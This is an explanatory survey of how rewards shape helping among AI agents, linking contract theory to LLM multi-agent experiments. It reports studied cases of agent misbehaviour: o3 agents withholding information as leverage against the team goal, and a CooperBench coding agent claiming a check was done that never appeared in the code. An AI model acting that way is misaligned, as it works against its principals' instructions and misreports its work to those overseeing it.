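# Incentives for helping in multi-agent AI systems

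## The basic model of helping, rewards and contracts

In a multi-agent AI system, several programs work on related tasks, and one can often raise another's output at some loss to itself. Whether it does so depends partly on its incentives, meaning what it stands to gain from its own results, others' results and the act of helping. Economists studied this problem in firms decades before anyone built such systems, and their contract theory supplies most of the vocabulary. The experiments come from machine learning, where the agents are either policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or language models that act through messages and software tools.

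This section's running example is a team of coding agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to work in teams of copies of itself, in which a chief agent hires up to eight specialists and all of them share files and a message board. One such team was writing a decompression library in Rust. A specialist noticed that a routine still lacked two kinds of decoding, which blocked work on the team's gunzip tool. Although the specialist had other work it could begin, on the bzip2 format, it posted what it had found and offered to write the missing decoders for a teammate.

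An agent is any program that chooses actions. The principal sets the agents' rewards or contracts, and can be a designer, a firm or another program. For the Rust team, it was the researchers. Each agent has its own task, and help is an action that raises another agent's output or chance of success. Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-agent Situations*, drew this distinction between own tasks and help for workers who divide their effort between their own jobs and those of colleagues.

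The cost of helping is whatever the helper gives up. For the Rust specialist, this is the computation it uses for the decoders and any reward it would have earned on bzip2 in the meantime. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) counts both parts. In its text game, an agent can pay a fee of 0.10 to look up a danger that threatens another agent, but it then forfeits a reward of 0.35 for a local question, so the total cost of helping is 0.45.

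### When helping pays

Let *b* be the gain to the other agent's output, or the expected gain if the help may fail. Let *s* be the share of that gain that reaches the helper, *p* any bonus for the act of helping, and *c* the helper's private cost. An agent that cares only for its own reward helps when

*s* × *b* + *p* > *c*.

Help benefits the team whenever *b* exceeds *c*, whoever receives the gain. The problem arises when *b* exceeds *c* but the helper's own share of the gain is less than *c*, so the helper would lose by helping. Malenfant's game rests on the same comparison between a private share and a private cost.

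Suppose the decoders would increase the teammate's output by 5 units and reduce the specialist's by 2, for a net team gain of 3. Whether the specialist helps depends on the reward scheme. An own-output reward depends only on the agent's own results, while a team-output reward depends only on the whole team's results. The principal can divide a team-output reward among the agents or give each agent the full amount.

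| Reward scheme | Share *s* | Helper receives | Help at a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-output reward | 0 | 0 | No |
| Team output in equal shares, 2 agents | 1/2 | 2.50 | Yes |
| Team output in equal shares, 3 agents | 1/3 | 1.67 | No |
| Team output in equal shares, 10 agents | 1/10 | 0.50 | No |
| Full copy of team output to every agent | 1 | 5.00 | Yes, at any team size |
| Own-output reward and a bonus of 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 | Yes |

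Without a bonus, the helper's share must exceed *c*/*b*, which is 0.4 here. An equal division between two agents meets this condition, but one among three does not, even though *b* and *c* are unchanged. A mixed reward, which puts one weight on the agent's own results and another on those of others, works if the weight on others is above 0.4. In the team of three, where the helper already receives 1.67, adding a bonus above one third of a unit is enough. A bonus above 2 is enough without any share, but it also rewards help that achieves nothing, because it is sufficient whatever the value of *b*.

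The example assumes that the helper alone bears the cost, as with effort or a fee. If the specialist instead gives up 2 units of its own output, and the team divides all output equally, the team shares that loss too. In a team of three, the helper then loses two thirds of a unit and gains five thirds, so it is better off helping. Whether the helper benefits can therefore depend on the form of the cost, even when the act and the division of output are the same. Experiments differ in the form of cost they use, so readers need to check it before comparing results.

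The inequality doesn't always predict whether an agent will help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built an environment in which ten language-model agents need information from each other to finish their tasks. Sending information costs the sender nothing, and each agent's revenue depends only on the tasks it submits. So *s*, *p* and *c* are all zero, and a selfish agent is indifferent. The prompt, however, instructs every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Yadav and colleagues call this difference between what agents are told to maximise and what their own payoff rewards the instruction-utility gap. An agent that followed the instruction would always share, while one that followed its payoff might or might not. According to the inequality, even a tiny bonus for sending should be enough to make the selfish agent share. In the experiment,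 a small payment to the sender did raise output among models that had been withholding information.

### Moral hazard, free-riding and social dilemmas

An agent makes too little effort when others receive most of the benefit and the principal can neither observe the effort nor write a contract on it. Economists call this moral hazard. Malenfant distinguishes this problem of hidden actions from adverse selection, which concerns hidden facts about an agent's characteristics before the dealings begin. In Holmström's 1982 model, the standard one for teams, there is generally no rule for dividing the output exactly among the members that leads them to make the efficient effort.

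Software agents have this problem too, even though they leave logs. In the teams of Zarov and colleagues, every agent can read the full working record of every other, but a record of what an agent did doesn't measure what its actions were worth. If the library passes its tests, somebody still has to work out how much of that success is due to the decoders and how much to the agent that pointed out they were missing. This is the problem of credit assignment, and until it is solved, the principal cannot simply pay each agent for its contribution.

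Free-riding means taking a share of the team's reward while leaving the effort to others. Suppose three agents share output equally, each has one opportunity to help a teammate on the terms above, and the gains simply add up. If all three help, output rises by 15, and each agent receives 5, gives up 2 and keeps 3. An agent that withholds its help while the other two help receives a third of 10, or 3.33, and gives up nothing, so it is 0.33 better off. If the other two do not help either, withholding is again better by 0.33, since a lone helper receives 1.67 and gives up 2. Each agent therefore withholds, whatever it expects the others to do, and all three end with nothing when each could have had 3. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating though all would gain if all cooperated.

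In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) watched one develop in training. Four copies of a small language model each held a private number, and the team could succeed only if at least one of them submitted the complete list in order. In one condition, an agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct. Sending its number then helped only its teammates, and the tokens it used (the units of text that a model generates) slightly reduced its reward. As training went on, more agents waited to read others' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually never sent theirs. These teams succeeded 13% of the time, against 93% for teams in which every agent received the full team reward. The inequality predicts this difference between *s* = 0 and *s* = 1 when *c* is small but positive. Jha and colleagues ran each condition only once, on a model of 0.6 billion parameters, but the 80-point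 gap leaves little doubt about the direction of the effect.

Some failures to help are not social dilemmas. In Yadav and colleagues' environment, no agent gains by withholding help, so if agents do withhold it, the payoffs cannot be the reason.

### Three meanings of "incentive"

Contract theory was written for employees, who know the terms, want the money, dislike at least some of the effort, and can leave if the offer is too poor. With an AI agent, some of these conditions can hold without the others. Researchers use "incentive" to mean a reward signal in training, a payoff described in a prompt, or money or compute that is actually transferred.

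During training, an algorithm scores the agent's attempt and makes the actions behind a good score more probable, and the model need never see the score. Jha and colleagues have eight teams attempt the same problem, compare each team's reward with the average of the eight, and raise or lower the probability of everything that the team's members wrote. For an agent in training, the inequality therefore describes where its behaviour is likely to drift under enough training, which may be far from where it starts. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of drift in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other. The language models began with higher average rewards than greedy play would bring, and training on their own rewards moved them towards greedy play.

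A payoff in a prompt is text that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so its effect depends on how the model interprets it. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) promised five models from 2024 and 2025 tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars for correct answers to hard academic questions, and found no meaningful overall change in accuracy. But a model may already be answering such questions as well as it can. Whether to help is a choice between actions, and stated payoffs can strongly affect it. When Malenfant varied the agent's share of the team's reward and the fee for helping, GPT-5.6 Sol switched from refusing to helping at almost exactly the share calculated from the payoffs, with a mean error of 0.013.

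Other models in the same experiment behaved differently. Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs correctly, yet it still helped in 97.9% of the decisions in which helping lowered its own payoff. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. The inequality assumes that an agent both understands its payoff and maximises it, and Fable 5 evidently did only the first.

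Described payoffs can also change behaviour when they should not. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports the effect of multiplying all the payoffs in a game by a constant. This changes only the units and leaves every comparison between actions the same, because *s* × *b*, *p* and *c* in the inequality all grow by the same factor. Yet it shifted measured cooperation by up to 0.636 (for Grok), often in opposite directions for different models. In experiments on people, large changes in real money change behaviour only modestly. A single run with "5 points" and "2 points" in the prompt is therefore weak evidence about what the same model would do with 500 and 200.

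In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of Claude used real money to buy and sell personal belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one, in which the agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000. The gains went to the employees rather than the agents, except for 19 ping-pong balls that one agent bought as a gift for itself on its owner's instructions. An owner's stake in a deal can influence such an agent only through its training or its prompt. In this experiment, prompting agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices buyers paid, or on the prices sellers obtained after adjusting for their higher asking prices.

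Money and compute can also act by a second route, changing what an agent is able to do. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) compares the two routes in an experiment of 240 runs. When a fixed small model did the work, the rate of verified success was 3.3 percentage points lower with a message that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success, a difference well within chance. Replacing the fixed model with a system that allocated resources to each task raised success on scheduling problems to 100%, from 60% with the neutral prompt and 53% with the bonus message. Success on the other three kinds of task was already at the ceiling, so the evidence for this improvement comes from only one kind of task. Still, no reward will get an agent to help a teammate if it lacks the compute to do so.

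For these reasons, a finding about one sort of incentive need not hold for another. For example, a principal can give every agent a full copy of the team reward in training without spending anything, because a program can enter the same number for ten agents as easily as for one. A firm that promised each of ten agents the full reward in money would owe 50 units for help that produced 5.

Helping behaviour learned in training may not carry over to other settings. Zarov and colleagues trained their agents on a common reward, and the proportion of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered help to a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%. They also tested the model at successive stages of training in a public goods game, in which players decide how much of an endowment to pay into a common pool. They did not train the model on this game but described it in the prompt. Without punishment,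 average contributions were 81% of the endowment at training step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to between 50% and 53% by the end. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The model's reasoning did not become more openly self-interested, so these results do not establish that training made it selfish. It may have learned to attend more closely to immediate payoffs, which favour keeping the money when there is no punishment.

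## How helping is measured

Counting offers of help and counting payments into a common pool lead to different conclusions about whether training made Zarov and colleagues' agents more helpful. Neither count shows whether any teammate ended up better off. Researchers can measure the team's output, the helping acts, the effect of each act on its recipient, and the reason for each act. A single short episode can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

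### A worked example

In the invented log below, agents A and B have two coding tasks each, and the team's output is the number of tasks they submit. A can complete A1 alone but needs a test file for A2, which it can ask B to send. B needs a header layout for B1 and a checksum table for B2, and A can look up either for a small fee. B acts first in each round.

| Round | Agent B | Agent A |
|---|---|---|
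| 1 | Asks A for the layout and the table | Submits A1; writes in its private notes that it will send both items so that B owes it a favour |
| 2 | Waits | Pays to look up the layout and sends it; tells B that the table will follow; asks B for the test file |
| 3 | Submits B1; sends the test file | Submits A2, using a copy of the test file that it had found in a shared folder |

The number of helping acts depends on whether one counts plans, offers or deliveries. In a team that submitted three of its four tasks, agent A planned to send two items, offered one (the table) and delivered the other, while agent B delivered one item without any recorded plan. The log therefore contains two plans, one offer and two deliveries. Zarov and colleagues counted plans and offers, so their method would count the table as help even though it never arrived.

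An act's effect on the recipient is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act. This is the gain *b* in the inequality for helping. B could not have submitted B1 without the layout, so B gained one task from receiving it. A gained nothing from receiving the test file, because A already had a copy. A's notes mention a future favour as a reason for helping, while B gave no reason.

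Output alone is weak evidence of help. If B had guessed the layout correctly, the team would have submitted the same three tasks without A's lookup. Similarly, after automatic prompt optimisation, one model in Malenfant's game predicted the hidden danger from the visible text and reached full team success with almost no lookups. Output can also hide poor coordination. In *AsynCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of coding agents, the average team passed 48.0% of the tests but scored only 18.8% on a measure of whether the specialists had resolved the dependencies between their parts.

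### Measures in language-model studies

Yadav and colleagues define the first four measures in this table, and Malenfant uses the last two.

| Measure | What it counts | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | Truthful deliveries as a percentage of requests | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Pipeline efficiency | Tasks submitted as a percentage of those for which an agent had everything it needed | 3 of 3, or 100% |
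| Messages per task | Requests and deliveries divided by completed tasks | 5 over 3, or 1.7 |
| Output relative to perfect play | Completed tasks as a percentage of what an ideal policy completes | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Query rate | How often an agent pays to look something up for another, out of its chances to do so | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Information transfer | Whether the fact that the helper looked up reaches the other agent | 1 of 1 |

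Yadav and colleagues represent perfect play in their environment with a script that requests every missing piece of information from every agent that holds it, answers every request truthfully, and submits each task as soon as possible. Each task then takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The script finished 204 on average because sharing spread the pieces among the agents.

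The script also used 7.7 messages per task, compared with 3.1 for the best language model, so fewer messages are not necessarily better. When messages carry no penalty, a low number may only mean that the agents asked for too little.

The response rate can exceed 100% because it includes unsolicited deliveries. It also doesn't account for delay. An agent that always answers two rounds late can have a perfect response rate, but each task then takes four rounds instead of two, and the team's output halves. Pipeline efficiency doesn't reflect the delay either, because a task counts as feasible only once the information arrives. In Yadav and colleagues' results, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and submitted 95.4% of feasible tasks, yet reached only 50.4% of perfect play.

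Readers also need to check how "pipeline efficiency" was calculated. Yadav and colleagues reported that o3-mini's efficiency fell from 95.4% to 46.8% when they doubled the number of agents. The second figure is output divided by the theoretical maximum, or 187 tasks out of 400. By the same calculation, the original team of ten scored 51.4% (102.8 out of 200), so doubling the team made a much smaller difference than the reported fall suggests.

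Scoring a team as a percentage of the best possible output can overstate how much its members help if they would earn something by doing nothing. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a public goods game in which the pool doubles every contribution and divides the result equally. Each player ends with 1 unit if nobody contributes and 2 if everybody does, so a group that contributes nothing would score 50%. To avoid this, the paper rescales the group's total so that the worst possible outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

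A collective-risk game shows why counting helpful acts can mislead. Four players each keep or give up one unit, and everyone receives two units if at least two players give. The group's total is 4 if nobody gives, 3 if one player gives and 10 if two do. A count of helpful acts would rank a group with one giver above a group with none, even though its total is lower.

### Designs that identify a cause

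Output may be low because agents failed to help or because they failed to ask for help and use it. Yadav and colleagues separate these causes by automating one side of the exchange. In one condition, software sends all the necessary requests, and the model decides whether to answer them. In the other, software answers every request truthfully, and the model decides what to ask for and when to submit. Low output should reflect withheld or late help in the first condition and poor decisions about what to request or when to submit in the second.

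The separation isn't perfect. With automatic requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50.4% to 17.2% of perfect play, which is odd if the change only improved the requests. Its pipeline efficiency also fell, from 95.4% to 60.7%, because its agents left many tasks unsubmitted even though they had all the information. Withholding can't explain those unsubmitted tasks. The large number of requests may have made the whole job harder.

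Another design replaces the partner with a script. In an ordinary team, an agent may refuse to help because it expects its partner to waste the help. Malenfant's scripted partners removed this uncertainty: the team succeeded if the tested agent looked up the danger and failed if it did not. The agent's choice then depended only on its own payoff. The cost of helping was the fee *k* plus the forfeited local reward of 0.35. With two agents, success was worth *α* to an agent whose share of the team's reward was *α*. Helping therefore paid when

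*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

With equal shares, *α* is 0.5, and helping is worthwhile only if the fee is below 0.15. Malenfant varied the fee and the share independently, because a model that merely avoided fees would respond to changes in the fee but not in the share. Raising the fee makes helping less worthwhile for the team as well as the helper, while changing the share only moves credit between agents, since the shares add up to one. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to both, and it looked up the danger in 0% of decisions just below the calculated boundary, 68.9% at the boundary and 100% just above it.

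Results with a scripted partner may not hold for one that acts freely. The partners that Fable 5 nearly always helped were scripted. When its partner was another freely acting agent, its query rate was 55.6% with no fee, 5.6% with a fee of 0.15 and zero with a fee of 0.40. Either experiment alone would have been misleading about how this model responds to cost. One difference is that the script guaranteed that help would succeed, whereas teams of freely acting Fable 5 agents never succeeded, whatever the fee.

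Scripted partners can also reveal contributions that no payoff explains. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, the players lost their remaining units with a certain probability. When five scripted partners contributed nothing, the tested model could not reach the target alone, and when all five contributed 4 every round, they reached it without the model. The model could only lose by contributing in either case, but none of the five models tested consistently kept all its units. Four of the five also contributed when the probability of loss was zero. An observer who saw only successful groups of identical models would have mistaken their contributions for a sensible response to the risk.

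Willis and colleagues extend the scripted-partner method to every possible history. They ask a model to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a program. In a four-player game of seven rounds, they run each program 30 times against each of the 5,461 possible sequences of the other players' behaviour. This covers situations that ordinary play might never reach. However, the model writes the strategy in advance, and it might act differently if it chose round by round.

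A researcher can test whether a particular act of help mattered by replaying the episode without it. In the log, the team would complete one fewer task without the layout and the same number without the test file. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the two versions may differ by chance, and the comparison needs repeated runs. To guard against lucky guesses, Malenfant's replay method constructs pairs of cases with the same visible text but different hidden dangers, and runs each with and without the lookup. A model that always makes the same guess from the text can be right in only one case of each pair, so success in both is evidence that it used the information from the lookup.

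### What visible reasoning shows about motive

Agent A's note about a favour shows that A wrote down this reason, but not that the reason motivated it. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 "private thoughts" for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39.3% of o3's thoughts. They regard the phrases, taken together, as signs of deliberate choice, but acknowledge that a model may be rationalising. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained such phrases, even though o3-mini did about as badly as o3 when software made the requests. The absence of selfish language is therefore poor evidence that a model is sharing.

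Yadav and colleagues describe an agent's thoughts as reasoning that comes before its actions, but the example in their prompt lists the actions first. A model that copies this format writes its choice before explaining it. The explanation can still influence later rounds, because the prompt includes the agent's earlier thoughts.

Visible reasoning is better evidence of what a model understands. Huynh and colleagues asked models in separate calls which of two strategies had the higher average payoff, and did not feed the answers into the game. Several models answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk rose, but kept contributing about the same amount. Misunderstanding the payoffs cannot explain their behaviour.

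To test a motive, a researcher has to change whatever the agent gives as its reason. If A still sends the layout after learning that B will leave before it can return the favour, then A did not need to expect a favour in return to help. Huynh and colleagues made this kind of change by telling models that only their own payoff mattered. Most models then contributed less at zero risk, whereas making the wording more neutral had no such effect. At least some of the earlier giving seems to have depended on what the models took their goal to be.

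### The main test environments

Two benchmarks from 2021 score cooperation in different ways. In *Watch-And-Help*, by Puig and colleagues, an agent watches a simulated person do a household task, infers the goal, and then helps with the same goal in another home. The scores are the success rate and the speed-up compared with the person working alone. The speed-up directly measures the helper's effect. *Melting Pot*, by Leibo and colleagues, places trained agents in games with unfamiliar partners and measures the trained agents' average reward. This tests whether social behaviour carries over to new partners, but agents can also earn a high reward without helping.

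*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks built from 12 software libraries. Each agent receives a feature to write and cannot see the other's feature or working files, but the two can send each other messages. The features are compatible, although their code often overlaps. When both agents have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

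In the January 2026 version, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Exchanging messages reduced conflicts between the agents' edits but did not significantly improve success. Some failures resembled the missing table in the log: one agent promised a check at specific lines and reported it complete, but the merged code did not contain it. Khatua and colleagues add a human comparison in the version for the October 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. Under the same constraints, pairs of developers solved nine in ten tasks, while pairs of agents solved three in ten. The best models failed as a pair about half the time even when each agent could write its own feature alone, so weak coding skill cannot explain all the failures.

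More recent scores are much higher. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns recurring teamwork problems into rules that software applies to later work. It solved 371 of 469 tasks (79.1%) after they excluded 183 others as broken. The exclusions cannot account for the whole rise, because a 25% success rate on all 652 tasks would be 163 successes, or at most 35% of the remaining 469. Better models may account for some of it. On 47 tasks, the two-agent system solved 28 and a single agent with the same model solved 26. Adding a second agent did not reduce success here, although it did in the benchmark's original setup, but a difference of two tasks is too small to show that it helped.

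In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which changes to a game make cooperation worthwhile. They tested six models in four social dilemmas, first unchanged and then with each of four mechanisms. The mechanisms let players meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, delegate their choice to a mediator with a public plan, or agree on contracts with payments that depended on their actions. In the unchanged games, all the models consistently defected. Contracts and mediation worked best, and repetition worked much less well when partners kept changing.

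A contract works by changing the payoffs. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators receive 2 each, two defectors receive 1 each, and a lone defector receives 3 while its partner receives 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must give its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

The universal defection in these games seems to conflict with the giving that Huynh and colleagues found at zero risk. The instructions probably explain some of the difference. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models selfish goals, while Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt included no personal goal and contained two hints at an equal split. A cooperation rate therefore describes how a model behaves under a particular prompt as well as a particular reward.

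If an environment has only one reward scheme, a low score cannot show whether another scheme would have produced more help. The environments differ in this respect:

| Environment | Main score | Does it vary the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| *Watch-And-Help* | Success and speed-up with a helper | No |
| *Melting Pot* | Average reward among unfamiliar partners | No, each game has fixed rewards |
| CooperBench, by Khatua and colleagues | Whether the merged code passes both sets of tests | No |
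| Public goods and resource games, by Willis and colleagues | Group total between the worst and best outcomes | No, it varies the instruction to be selfish or collective |
| CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues | Average payoff under each mechanism | Yes with contracts; the other mechanisms leave the payoffs of the basic game unchanged |
| Collective-risk game, by Huynh and colleagues | Contributions and expected payoffs | Yes, through the probability of loss |
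| Information-sharing game, by Yadav and colleagues | Output relative to perfect play | Yes, with or without a bonus for sharing |
| Costly-lookup game, by Malenfant | Query rate and team success | Yes, through the fee, the team reward and the agent's share |

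## Paying each agent for its own output

A selfish agent rewarded only for its own output, with no bonus, won't give help that lowers its own reward, however much a teammate would gain. It is indifferent to giving help that leaves its reward unchanged, so whether it gives that help depends on its instructions, its training and how it interprets the situation.

Part of the cost of helping comes from the reward itself, because time spent on others could have earned money at the agent's own task. Drago and Garvey (1993), in a draft of *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, model a worker who earns a piece rate *r* on their own output and a share *s* of the team's. A number *d*, from 0 to just under 1, measures how far own work and help compete for the worker's effort. At 0, the first minute of help costs nothing, however hard the worker has already worked. Near 1, only the total effort matters.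 If the cost of each kind of effort rises with its square, the best amount of help for the worker is

*h* = *s*/(1 + *d*) − *r* × *d*/(1 − *d*²),

or zero if this is negative. With *d* at 0.5 and a share of 0.3, the worker gives 0.2 units of help when there is no piece rate, and a piece rate of 0.3 removes all of it. With *d* at 0, the worker gives 0.3 units at any piece rate. For a software agent, *d* is partly a design choice. A fixed budget of tokens or turns makes help compete with the agent's own task, and an unlimited budget does not.

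People paid for their own performance do seem to lose income by helping colleagues. Brown and Heywood (2009) surveyed finance workers paid this way and found that those who said they did not help colleagues earned significantly more, especially where the individual incentives were strongest. Workers whose colleagues helped them also earned significantly more. A survey can't establish that refusing to help raised anyone's pay, since the most productive workers may have less time for others. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) that agents with separate rewards still sometimes help one another unasked, and that such help can harm third parties.

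### Pay for rank

A principal can also pay an agent according to how its output compares with that of others, for example by promoting the best performer. If the same luck, such as a slow test server, affects everyone, it cancels out in the comparison, and pay follows effort more closely. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, sets out this standard case for relative pay and its drawback: once agents can affect one another's results, each gains when the others do badly. In the inequality for helping, relative pay makes *s* negative, so an agent loses by helping even if the help takes no effort.

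Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, a smaller pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour, so some narrowing is efficient. This might explain why firms keep pay gaps small. Personnel managers often defended equal pay as a way to prevent disharmony, but the benefit to morale was far from obvious because better workers might resent it.

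In an invented example, two coding agents share 20 units of pay, and the one with the higher output gets more. Luck shifts the difference between their outputs by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from −20 to +20, so each unit of lead raises an agent's chance of getting the larger share by 1/40. An agent can work harder, which adds 5 to its own output and costs it 1. It can sabotage the other agent, which takes 5 from the other's output and costs 1.50. It can also help, which adds 5 to the other's output and costs 2, as in the earlier example. A lead of 5 raises an agent's expected pay by one eighth of the gap between the two shares.

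| Pay of winner and loser | Value of a lead of 5 | Work harder? | Sabotage? | Change in each agent's output | Helper's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 7 | 0.75 | No | No | 0 | 2.75 |
| 15 and 5 | 1.25 | Yes | No | +5 | 3.25 |
| 18 and 2 | 2.00 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 4.00 |

With the widest gap, both agents work harder and sabotage each other. The sabotage cancels out the extra work, so their outputs don't change, and each agent bears a cost of 2.50 without gaining anything. Narrowing the gap to 10 stops the sabotage but keeps the extra work, at no extra expense to the principal. This depends on sabotage costing more than work. If sabotage were cheaper, every gap large enough to make the agents work harder would also make them sabotage each other. In every row, an agent that helps is worse off than one that doesn't, and would be even if helping were free.

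Sabotage also happens outside offices. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines it as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning, and lists examples from sport, war, promotion contests, and political and marketing campaigns.

The argument assumes that the recipient gets all the credit for the help. Drago and Garvey let the supervisor credit part of it to the helper. If the two share the credit equally, helping doesn't change their relative standing. If the helper gets three quarters, it gains half a unit on the recipient for each unit of help, so a larger prize encourages helping. Relative pay is therefore most damaging when the principal knows least about who helped whom.

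### Evidence from Australian workplaces

Drago and Garvey tested the theory on a 1988 survey of employees at 23 Australian workplaces, most of them in manufacturing. Of the 2,066 employees who received the questionnaire, 839 returned usable responses. A researcher visited each site to sort people into workgroups, and the main analysis covers 723 people in 82 groups. Drago and Garvey measured helping with a question about how often fellow employees refused to let others use their tools, equipment or machinery. Asking about colleagues avoided relying on people's accounts of their own generosity. Among the 723 people, 405 answered "never".

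The survey did not record the value of a promotion, so the researchers estimated it. They predicted each person's weekly earnings from schooling, job tenure, occupation, hours and similar facts, and treated any pay above the prediction as a prize already won. They calculated a group's expected prize by multiplying the proportion of members paid above the prediction by those members' average excess. This measure is rough because some of the excess may be pay for skills that the prediction did not include.

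Groups with larger prizes reported less help. For a typical group with longer average tenure, the draft estimates a 51.5% chance that a respondent would say colleagues never refused to lend tools. Raising the expected prize from $30.25 to $62.83 a week lowered that chance to 41.6% with other things equal, or to 47.3% after allowing for how the prize's effect varied with the range of tasks and with how often supervisors met the group. Roughly doubling the prize therefore had a moderate effect on lending tools, a drop of about 4 to 10 percentage points.

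Groups with larger prizes had less absenteeism, whereas if unequal pay reduced helping simply because people resented it, it should also have reduced their own effort. General measures of pay inequality within a group did not predict helping either. Both results favour the contest explanation over resentment, although neither can rule out some other difference between the groups. The prize effect held when the researchers compared groups within the same workplace, but it was less stable when they also split the sample by tenure.

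In the draft, workers in groups with more individual piece-rate pay reported more help, which was not the predicted effect. The result came entirely from the groups with longer tenure. Drago and Garvey suggest that repeated dealings explain it. Under a piece rate, help raises the pay of the worker who receives it, so colleagues who expect to work together for years have more reason to exchange favours. A promotion contest doesn't give them this common interest, because helping a rival still helps the rival win.

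In the published article, *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey, 1998), promotion incentives still reduce helping, but piece rates and profit-sharing appear to have little effect on it. This fits the simple theory reasonably well, because lending a tool takes little effort, and a worker rewarded for their own output is indifferent to giving help that takes none. The Australian evidence therefore supports the claim that pay for rank discourages help, but gives little reason to think that piece rates discourage help that takes little effort.

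### Free help among language models

Yadav and colleagues built their environment to test this case of indifference. Each of the ten agents starts with ten of the 100 pieces of information, and each task needs four. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can take any number of actions in each of the 20 rounds, and they keep a copy of whatever they send. The agent that submits a task earns $10,000, and the agents that supplied the pieces earn nothing. An agent can send a false value, and if it does, the recipient loses half its revenue for the task and the sender loses nothing.

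The prompt tells every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue, but the payoffs reward each agent for its own output. This mismatch is the instruction-utility gap. Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, using teams of ten copies of the same model and five runs per condition. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. The table gives output as a percentage of the perfect-play script's output.

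| Model | Model does everything | Software sends the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

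Some models came close to the maximum output once software made the requests, so an own-output reward does not by itself prevent free help. OpenAI's o3 produced only a third as much as o3-mini, a weaker OpenAI model. Across all eight models, output barely correlated with general ability, measured by scores from people's votes between chatbot answers (*r* = 0.16). But with only eight models, the 95% interval around that correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

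The automated runs suggest different problems in different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well when software made its requests, but it asked for too little or submitted too few tasks when it had to manage its own work. The models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini exceeded 90% of the ceiling when software answered every request, which shows that they could request information and submit tasks. They fell below 20% when software made the requests and they had to answer. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models understood the task and withheld information.

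Their search of the agents' private thoughts gives some support to this for o3. Terms such as "leverage", "trade" and "bargaining position" appeared 27.1 times per thousand words in o3's thoughts and 14.1 times in GPT-5-mini's, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece worth 100 would be "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, to "retain what I need". Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents instead wrote about answering requests first to build goodwill.

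Those two o3 remarks are also evidence of misunderstanding. A piece's value is only a number to copy correctly, and a piece valued at 100 earns no more than any other. An agent also keeps its copy of any piece it sends, so it has no need to withhold one. The example prompt in the paper tells agents to "transfer" information and never mentions this. An agent could work it out, because pieces it has sent stay on its list, but one that did not would have thought that sending a piece meant losing it.

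Agents may also have an indirect reason to withhold. Sending a piece doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, but the agents interact for 20 rounds and remember what happened, so an agent that cares about its own revenue could offer its pieces only in exchange for others. This was plainly a poor way to maximise the team's revenue. It also did little for the individual agents, since a team of ten o3 agents completed only 34 tasks, an average of 3.4 each.

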